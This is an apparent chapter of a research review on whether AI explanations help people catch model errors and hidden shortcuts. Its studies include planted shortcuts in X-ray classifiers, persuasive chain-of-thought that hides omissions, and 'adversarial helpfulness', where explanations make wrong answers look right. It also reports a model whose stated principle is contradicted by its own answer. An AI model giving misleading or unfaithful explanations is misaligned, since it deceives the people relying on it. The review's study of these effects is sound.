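### Has anyone tested the abnormality goal?

No published experiment appears to have tested abnormality as Lai and colleagues define it. This would mean selecting the features a person would not expect and measuring whether that person finds more faults. Two later studies come close in different ways.

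*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) used language models to turn feature attributions into advice for students on online courses, with prompts based on several theories of explanation. The abnormality prompt asked for a cause that was unusual, recent and within the student's control, so it combined abnormality with changeability. Another prompt asked for relevant causes but told the language model to leave out what the student already knew, so "relevant" meant almost the opposite of what it means in the film-review study. The 114 university students who compared the explanations did not have to spot wrong predictions. They clearly preferred the language models' explanations to the output of standard methods, but their ratings did not differ significantly between theories.

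The second study, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), measured learning. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Most people would choose resistance training, while the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and can be done indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, and covers only the points on which the two exercises differ.

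To find those points, the system predicts the likely human choice with a model trained on earlier participants' answers. It then compares the two exercises on each dimension, such as intensity or flexibility:

difference = expert weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

Here "fit" is how well the exercise suits the character on that dimension, and the weight is how much the dimension matters according to an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The explanation omits dimensions with a difference of zero.

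The 628 participants took a short test without AI before and after 14 assisted decisions. After adjusting for first-test scores, participants who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right on the second test, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who never had AI help. The advantage over ordinary explanations was modest (d = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation) but statistically significant. Participants scored 41% when the system contrasted the AI's choice with a random exercise instead of the one a person would likely choose. This suggests that predicting what people will think helps, but the difference from 47% was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

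Over-reliance was the same with both kinds of explanation, at 58%. This is little evidence about whether surprising reasons expose errors, because whenever the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose wrongly. People therefore expected the bad advice, and the explanation compared it with an even worse option. The surprise also concerned the AI's choice rather than its reasons, which were predictable, such as that flexibility matters to someone who wants to be flexible.

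### Sorting cases by how far the reasons agree

Instead of filtering each explanation, a developer can measure how far the model's reasons match human ones across thousands of cases, and then decide which to inspect. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, do this with three scores. S is the set of features that mattered to the model according to an attribution method, and G is the set that a person marked as relevant:

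- Overlap (IoU) = features in both sets ÷ features in either set
- Ground truth coverage (GTC) = features in both sets ÷ features in G
- Saliency coverage (SC) = features in both sets ÷ features in S

In the science-fiction review, S contains ten words. Suppose a reader marks eight words ("bad", "good", "fun", "cheesy", "annoying", "great", "decent" and "typical"). Five of these are also in S, so IoU is 5/13 ≈ 0.38, GTC is 5/8 ≈ 0.63 and SC is 5/10 = 0.5. The model used most of the words the reader marked, but half of the words it used were ones the reader hadn't marked.

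Boggust and colleagues combine these scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns:

| Agreement between model and person | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same features (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only part of the person's features (high SC, low GTC) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The person's features and others (high GTC, low SC) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
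| Few features in common (low IoU) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The table separates whether the model's reasons are expected from whether its answer is right. A "confuser" has expected reasons and a wrong answer. In one example, the model used the right part of a photograph but answered "motor scooter" where the official label was "moped", so the label may be what's wrong. "Sufficient context" cases have right answers for unexpected reasons, such as recognising a snowmobile by the rider's helmet. Someone who inspects only the model's mistakes will never see these cases.

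A dermatologist spent half an hour using the tool to examine a model that classifies skin lesions as cancerous or benign. In some correct predictions, the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it. The dermatologist found this intriguing, since cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge, and wondered whether the model could detect changes that doctors miss. In other cases, the model had ignored the lesion and relied on distant skin or on artefacts in the image that occurred only in benign examples. A few of these cases seemed tolerable to the dermatologist, who said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

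Hiding everything doctors consider irrelevant would have concealed both the possible discovery and the fault. Sorting kept them visible and showed how common the fault was. But the case studies involved only two experts, this dermatologist and a machine learning researcher. The researcher found mistakes in the human annotations of a dataset they had already studied. Neither case study had a comparison group, so they show how people can use the tool but not how much it helps.

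The method also requires someone to mark the relevant features, which is expensive, and the marks may not reflect how people really decide. For example, an outline around a dog treats every pixel inside it as relevant, although a person may need only the face to recognize the dog. If the attribution method is unfaithful, the scores don't measure how well the model's reasons match human ones.

### Scoring explanations against expert criteria

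Language models can write their explanations in prose, which has no fixed set of features to compare. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely such explanations match the reasoning of experts. Its benchmark covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from published research, and experts in the field checked it. The experts left about 90% of the criteria unchanged. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk.

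Another language model scores each explanation. It first splits the explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions, and discards claims that have no basis in the input or do not help explain the prediction. It then groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). A claim that belongs to several groups keeps its highest rating. The final score is the average over all claims, with discarded claims counted as 0.

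Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk makes five claims. The patient's fever and fast heart rate together match a criterion completely, so each scores 1. A vague remark about blood pressure scores 0.5. The patient's age of 37 supports no criterion, so it scores 0. A statement that the patient looks distressed, which the model made up, also scores 0. The explanation's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

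Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, with four prompting methods each. Scores for recognising emotions in online comments ranged from 0.66 to 0.92, while those for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

The score helps doctors check an explanation against what they know, but it cannot identify new discoveries. If a model found a real warning sign of sepsis that no expert had thought of, the claim would match no criterion and score 0, the same as an invented symptom. Shared Interest would at least put a correct prediction made for unfamiliar reasons in its own category, where someone could investigate it.

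Havaldar and colleagues also checked whether answers were more accurate when the explanations matched expert reasoning. Across the seven tasks and four prompting methods, most of the correlations were weak or statistically insignificant, although the benchmark was large enough to detect moderate ones. A doctor would therefore have had little basis for trusting one of these models because its reasons sounded medically sensible.

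## Wrong answers accompanied by convincing explanations

Explanations could protect people from mistakes if wrong answers came with reasons that look wrong, because a recruiter or doctor could then notice this and reject the answer. Hiding irrelevant words made this easier in one of the film-review experiments, but the explanations people usually get don't hide them.

### Job applicants with scores that were too low

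Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, an experiment in which 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score between 0% and 100%, supposedly from an algorithm. The researchers measured accuracy against earlier ratings by six graduate students in organisational psychology, which ranged from 50% to 70%. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

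Half the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score. It showed the influence of five features (work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English) on a scale from −2 to +2. For the wrong scores, the researchers moved each bar down by one or two points. One applicant had an above-average grade, spoke fluent English and was an expert in Microsoft Office, yet the chart showed the grade as a strong negative, English as a negative and Office as only a slight positive. The CV was on the same page, so anyone who compared the two could see that something was wrong.

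After rating each applicant, participants reported on five-point scales how unexpected the algorithm's score was and how much they trusted the algorithm. The first rating measures expectation violation, the perception that an output differs from what it should be. It averaged 3.36 for wrong scores and 2.74 for accurate ones, so participants noticed the errors to some extent. Trust averaged 2.53 for wrong scores and 2.97 for accurate ones.

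Hunsicker and colleagues then asked whether wrong scores reduced trust because people found them unexpected. A mediation analysis tests this by splitting an effect into two parts, one that runs through the proposed cause and one that does not:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of accuracy on violation × effect of violation on trust)

Accurate scores lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Accuracy therefore raised trust by about 0.45 points through expectation violation (−0.62 × −0.72). The total effect was 0.44, so the direct effect was about zero. Wrong scores reduced trust in the algorithm and its perceived competence only to the extent that people found the scores unexpected.

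Participants' behaviour followed a different pattern. Their own ratings were on average 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 points from the accurate ones. Expectation violation accounted for only about 5 points of this 12-point difference. Some people may simply have rated the applicant from the CV and ended up far from the score, without thinking about what it should be.

The mediation result is less certain than it looks from the numbers. Participants rated each applicant before saying whether the score was unexpected, so those who had just given a rating far above the score may have called it unexpected for that reason. Hunsicker and colleagues also registered a different mediation model before the experiment and chose this one while writing the paper.

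The researchers had predicted that the bar charts would make wrong scores seem more unexpected, but they did not. People who saw a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, but the chart made almost no difference for accurate scores. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale).

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave wrong scores more weight when charts accompanied them. The mere presence of an explanation may make a system look trustworthy, and feeling that they understand it may be enough for people to follow it. The study's design suggests a third reason. A low score matches a row of low bars, so people who check the chart against the score find nothing odd. They would be surprised only if they checked the chart against the CV, which takes five comparisons for every applicant.

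The evidence that the charts affected ratings comes from an exploratory analysis and covers one type of explanation. The data date from August and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. People who now use AI every day may expect different things from a score and be more or less impressed by an explanation.

### Transparent models and unusual apartments

Earlier experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, suggest that people don't notice more mistakes when they see the whole model instead of a chart about one output. The experiments involved 3,800 people, many of whom predicted apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's internal workings, while others saw a black box.

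People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes.

The mistakes concerned apartments with unusual features. In an experiment with 800 people, two of the apartments had unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the model could be expected to overestimate their prices. The researchers showed only some participants a message in red that the combination was unusual. This is close to the advice to mention abnormal (meaning rare) features, except that the message gave a reason to doubt the model instead of a reason for its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is the likely reason that transparency made people worse at spotting mistakes, since people working through a model's internals have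 less attention left for the apartment.

### Combining an explanation with one's own view

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied what people do with an explanation as they read it by asking 26 participants to think aloud. Most had experience with machine learning. Half guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI system that got ten of them right.

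For eight of these cases, the explanation was a feature attribution from LIME, the method used in the film-review experiments. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases in the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

Participants drew on three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI. The first was a strong view of the outcome. One participant, who knew that some truck drivers earn a lot, said, "So I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." The second was a view about the features, which let people object to the explanation's reasons. The third was a sense of when AI systems are unreliable, for instance when this one had also got the similar cases wrong.

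A surprising explanation should expose an error through the second kind of intuition, but it often did not. In 31 cases, the AI was wrong, the participant had been right when working alone, and the explanation was a feature attribution. Participants kept the right answer in only 13. In the biography task, they gave up the right answer ten times. Three times they had only a weak view of their own, and three times they agreed with the explanation. The other four times they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

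People can also explain away a surprise. One participant saw that the AI had answered "professor" while highlighting medical words, decided that "it could be medical professor", and accepted the answer. That may have been a good inference, but people can come to accept a wrong answer in the same way.

Objecting to the explanation could also lead people to wrong answers. With feature attributions, the AI and the participant's first answer were both right 95 times. Participants switched to a wrong answer in six of these, mostly because they disliked something in the explanation, such as the weight of a feature. When the explanation showed similar cases instead, no one made such a switch in 88 opportunities.

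The similar cases also led to better decisions overall:

| Share of correct decisions | Alone | With feature attributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone was right 62.5% of the time, so people who saw similar cases did better than they or the AI did alone. Feature attributions improved decisions when the AI was right but made them worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

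The proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues suggests why. An attribution comes only from the model, whereas the similar cases include their true answers, which are information about the world. When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had a concrete reason to doubt it, even if they didn't know which features should matter. The attributions also interfered with reading, and one participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. Chen, Liao and colleagues treat the numbers as exploratory because the study had only 26 participants, and the recorded reasoning is probably more informative than the percentages.

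### Highlights that people like

The explanations people rate as most helpful don't necessarily help them catch mistakes. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) first had 40 people answer questions about short texts and explain their answers, either in words or by highlighting parts of the text. Another 136 people then judged whether answers were right, believing that all the answers and explanations came from an AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group saw either human highlights, machine highlights, a written explanation, the answer marked in the text, or no explanation.

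One question asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The text gives the title as Khagan, but it also mentions that he was posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the machine highlights for this answer included "posthumously declared". A reader looking for words that fit the question will find them, although they support the wrong answer.

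Across all groups, participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). They rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than highlights from integrated gradients, the method that drew complaints about irrelevant words in González and colleagues' experiment. But they judged 81% of answers correctly with integrated gradients, 79% with no explanation, and 72% with human highlights.

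These differences were not statistically significant, since each group had only 15 or 16 people. The experiment cannot show that the unpopular highlights helped, but it gives no sign that the popular ones did. Participants also took longer with integrated gradients, and Pafla and colleagues speculate that the poor highlights made participants check the text more carefully.

Participants who trusted the AI more also judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly a result of the study's design, because the AI was wrong half the time and anyone who trusted it would make many mistakes. Trusting an AI that is usually right would often be better.

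Pafla and colleagues suspect that people judge highlights by comparing them with the words they would have chosen themselves. The researchers call this explanation confirmation bias and noticed it in themselves while preparing the materials. A similar comparison helped people detect errors in Yang, Folke and Shafto's experiment, where many of the AI's mistakes came with strange heatmaps. But such comparisons lead people to miss mistakes when the reasons for a wrong answer look normal.

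### The errors people miss in written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, gives readers more to check than a set of highlighted words. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which errors readers notice. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers started with sound reasoning and added a single type of error to some versions.

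Suppose the picture shows a man riding away on a neighbour's bicycle, and the verdict is "acceptable". An explanation with an omission might leave out whether the neighbour had agreed. One with a contradiction might include both the neighbour's objection and the conclusion that nobody minded. One with a hallucination might describe a permission note that appears in neither the picture nor the text.

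Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

| Error in the reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The first row shows how often people reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Omissions raised that share by only 24 percentage points, while the other errors raised it by more than 50. Contradictions and hallucinations appear in the text, where a reader can object to them. An omission may leave only sensible sentences, and readers may fill the gap without noticing or assume that the missing step was too obvious to mention.

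An explanation can therefore mislead even if the reader would expect every reason in it. This matters in practice because Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that six AI models had written themselves. Using another AI as a checker only partly solves the problem. When asked to find the inserted errors, the same six models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but 30–68% of the omissions.

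Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error trusted the system much less, giving it an average rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who did not. The average for sound reasoning was 3.23, so people who missed the flaw trusted the system about as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

Spotting the error may have lowered trust, or people who already disagreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning more critically and found more faults. Trust rose and fell closely with agreement (a correlation of 0.82), which suggests that many people judged the system mainly by its verdict.

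People were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt" (40.5%) than when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). Trust was about the same in both cases. All of these people had to answer a direct question about errors, so people who read an AI's reasoning without that prompt would probably notice fewer.

### Measuring false trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. These problems have definite answers, whereas people can disagree about which moral verdicts are wrong. The participants, all high school graduates, could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

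Five groups of 25 people saw the model's answer. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments afterwards.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

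Suppose one participant accepts five of the eight answers, and two of those are wrong. The false trust is 2/5 = 40%. A more cautious participant accepts only two answers, one of them wrong, so the false trust is 1/2 = 50%. The cautious person has the higher score despite accepting one wrong answer instead of two. The measure shows how much a person's approval of an answer is worth, but it does not show how many mistakes get past them, so the results need both figures:

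| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The one-sided argument made people accept slightly more wrong answers but had a much larger effect on right ones. The full reasoning hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted.

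People shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, but the model was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with the answer only and 7% with arguments for and against.

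Participants' ratings give better evidence that a convincing explanation can mislead people. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Unconvincing reasoning was a useful warning because it accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones.

The one-sided argument was the most popular explanation. People said in 83% of cases that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the argument to defend an answer it had not produced. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that researchers use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for the broader problem of explanations that make wrong answers look right. One likely cause is that developers train language models to give responses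 that people find satisfying.

Arguments for and against may work better because they supply an objection a novice would not have thought of. A step in the one-sided argument might surprise a physics teacher, but someone who cannot solve the problem doesn't know what to expect. The counterargument gives that person a specific reason to doubt the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar approach in medicine, where a language model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

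### Predicting a model's next answer

An explanation that fails to expose a wrong answer may still contain accurate information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study of 18 language models' explanations of their own answers. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. A separate predictor then guessed the model's answer for a slightly different patient, such as an older one. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

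The benefit of the explanation is the share of the predictor's mistakes that it removes:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were about 2 to 4 percentage points less useful. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain some information that another model's explanation does not.

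The predictors in this study were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped human participants, although how much they helped depended on how the researchers changed the questions. Participants who saw explanations were less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer had been wrong.

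These results are good evidence against the view that self-explanations are only fluent stories. They do not show that the explanations help people catch wrong answers. In Chen, Feng and colleagues' framework, that also requires some intuition about the task. Suppose a model classifies a 45-year-old patient as healthy and gives the patient's age as the reason. A reader can predict that it will also classify a similar 44-year-old as healthy, and that prediction may be correct even if both patients have heart disease.

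A cardiologist could use the same explanation to reject the diagnosis, because they know that the patient's chest pain matters more than the patient's age. The cardiologist might even suspect a fault in the whole model.

Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle. Many people hold the principle, so someone who read only the first answer would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

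## Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

A model can also give right answers for a bad reason. Suppose a model learns to estimate age from X-rays taken at several hospitals, one of which treats mostly young children and prints its tag on every X-ray. The model may use the tag instead of the bones. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Testing the model on more X-rays from the same hospitals won't reveal the problem, because the tag predicts age there too. An explanation that highlights the tag could reveal it, but only if somebody sees the explanation and finds it odd.

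### Wolves, huskies and snow

The classic evidence that this works comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, the attribution method used in the film-review experiments. They deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

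They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again:

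| Students (out of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. Both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it relied on snow, and 12 students had thought of this without seeing any explanation. The same people answered twice and there was no control group, so some may have noticed the snow just by looking again. The experiment also had no good classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the students would have distrusted one whose explanations happened to include some background.

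Another experiment in the paper did include a better model. One classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism with 94.0% accuracy, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. It had learned from details such as header information and authors' names. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of these features, scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. People without expertise in machine learning compared the two classifiers' explanations side by side, and were good at choosing the one that worked better on the web pages. Nobody had told them what was wrong with the first classifier, but its explanations showed the suspicious words, and people need no training to see that an author's name is a poor reason to classify a message as atheist.

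### Planting shortcuts in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, asked what happens when people don't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that a hospital is about to use to detect knee arthritis. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag.

The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know for certain which models were faulty. They trained models to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis in knees, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. For the faulty models, they altered the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, by adding an "MGH" tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

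They then checked that each model really had learned its shortcut. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the model did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and counted how many predictions switched to that class:

spurious score = predictions that switch to the shortcut's class ÷ images tested

Suppose the model classifies 200 untagged X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 on a shortcut, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 on all three shortcuts for every class.

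### When the heatmaps reveal the shortcut

With both kinds of model available, they could measure how far heatmaps distinguish them. They scored the visual similarity of two heatmaps on a scale where unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The comparisons were:

- Known shortcut: the faulty model's heatmap for an image with the shortcut, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut. A high score is good.
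- Unknown shortcut: the faulty model's heatmap for an ordinary image, against the sound model's heatmap for the same image. A high score is bad, because the faulty model looks normal.
- False alarm: the sound model's heatmap for an image with the shortcut, against the faulty model's heatmap for the same image. A high score is bad, because the sound model looks faulty.

They tested gradients and integrated gradients, which González and colleagues also compared, along with two relatives. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation ignores negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. For the hand X-rays, the scores were:

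| Shortcut and comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

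An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can confirm this fairly well by looking at tagged X-rays. The same check wouldn't work for the blur, because even blurred images produce heatmaps that look little like the ideal one.

The false alarms are more worrying. In the dog task, the researchers also compared the sound model's heatmaps for tagged photographs with the ideal heatmap for a model that uses only the tag. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.76, higher than the faulty model's 0.71. So an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from this whether the model used it. Part of the similarity may come from the measure, because the ideal heatmap is blank apart from the tag and any faint heatmap will resemble it somewhat. But the heatmaps may also highlight the tag because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026), which studied watermarks and lightness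 in images, concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is for the task, and a tag in white capitals stands out on any X-ray.

Heatmaps of this sort may mislead engineers as well as waste their time. In a 1,150-participant experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one group saw "explanations" that marked the visually prominent parts of each image and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

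The scores for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal a shortcut when the image lacks it. The scores for guided backpropagation support this conclusion (similarity of 0.64–0.75 for the tag across the three tasks). For the other methods, similarity was only 0.32–0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the faulty model's heatmaps looked different from the sound model's. This difference doesn't mean they looked wrong, because two sound models trained separately would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and none of the measures shows how different.

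The researchers also tested two methods that do not produce heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept, which the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's most influential training images were more often tagged, which is a useful clue if the user thinks to examine a tagged X-ray in the first place.

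### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues then randomly split 200 people into two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on a shortcut. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They looked at a dog-breed model's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

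| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know about the shortcut.

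Uninformed people did rate the faulty model lower when they had an explanation, giving it a 3 with any of the explanations and a 4 with none. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. With heatmaps or TCAV scores, they also rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. A rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from using the model, but it might lead somebody to check it again. People shown influential training images gave the sound model a 3 as well, so those images seem only to have made them more cautious about both models.

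Knowing about possible shortcuts made no difference to the median ratings of people who saw heatmaps. People are apparently unsure what they can conclude from a heatmap, even when they know what kind of fault to look for. This makes sense if heatmaps for sound models also highlight tags.

### Why a faulty model can look normal

The wolf experiment worked because snow was in the photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that a faulty model's explanations can look valid because not every input contains the shortcut. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked only one of five age groups, so the model still had to use the bones to tell the other four apart. An engineer who checks the model on untagged X-rays from another hospital may see heatmaps that highlight bones. These heatmaps are unsurprising and may even be faithful, because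 the model has no tag to use.

Inspecting more images makes an engineer more likely to find a shortcut, but only slowly. If 2% of the available images contain the shortcut, an engineer who inspects 20 at random has only a 33% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰), and needs 114 images for a 90% chance. To avoid this search, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected shortcut and asking for an explanation of the class that goes with it, but an engineer can only do this for a shortcut they already suspect.

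Some shortcuts also have no clear place in an image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to scale or colour, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) The blur is a shortcut of this kind. A heatmap can mark the background, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the grass or to its blur.

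### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

When the explanation that reveals a shortcut is rare, software can search for it. A method called SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image, compares each pair, and groups the similar ones. A person then looks at the groups instead of thousands of heatmaps. If the model recognises most horses by their shape but some by a copyright mark, the two strategies should form separate groups. The same idea works for sound. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for what recurred across many explanations and found a model that relied on laughter to detect applause.

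Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and in four of the nine the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the shortcuts. One model for detecting breast cancer in tissue scored 99% on images with the same bias as its training data, but only 55% on a balanced set, because it had learned the difference in colour between two hospitals' images.

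SpRAy worked very well on artificial images where the shortcut was background brightness. It did much worse on photographs of faces where the shortcut was how bold a watermark looked. In one version, people with bold watermarks were usually smiling, and SpRAy had to find the ten who were not. It put 30 images in that group, but only six belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

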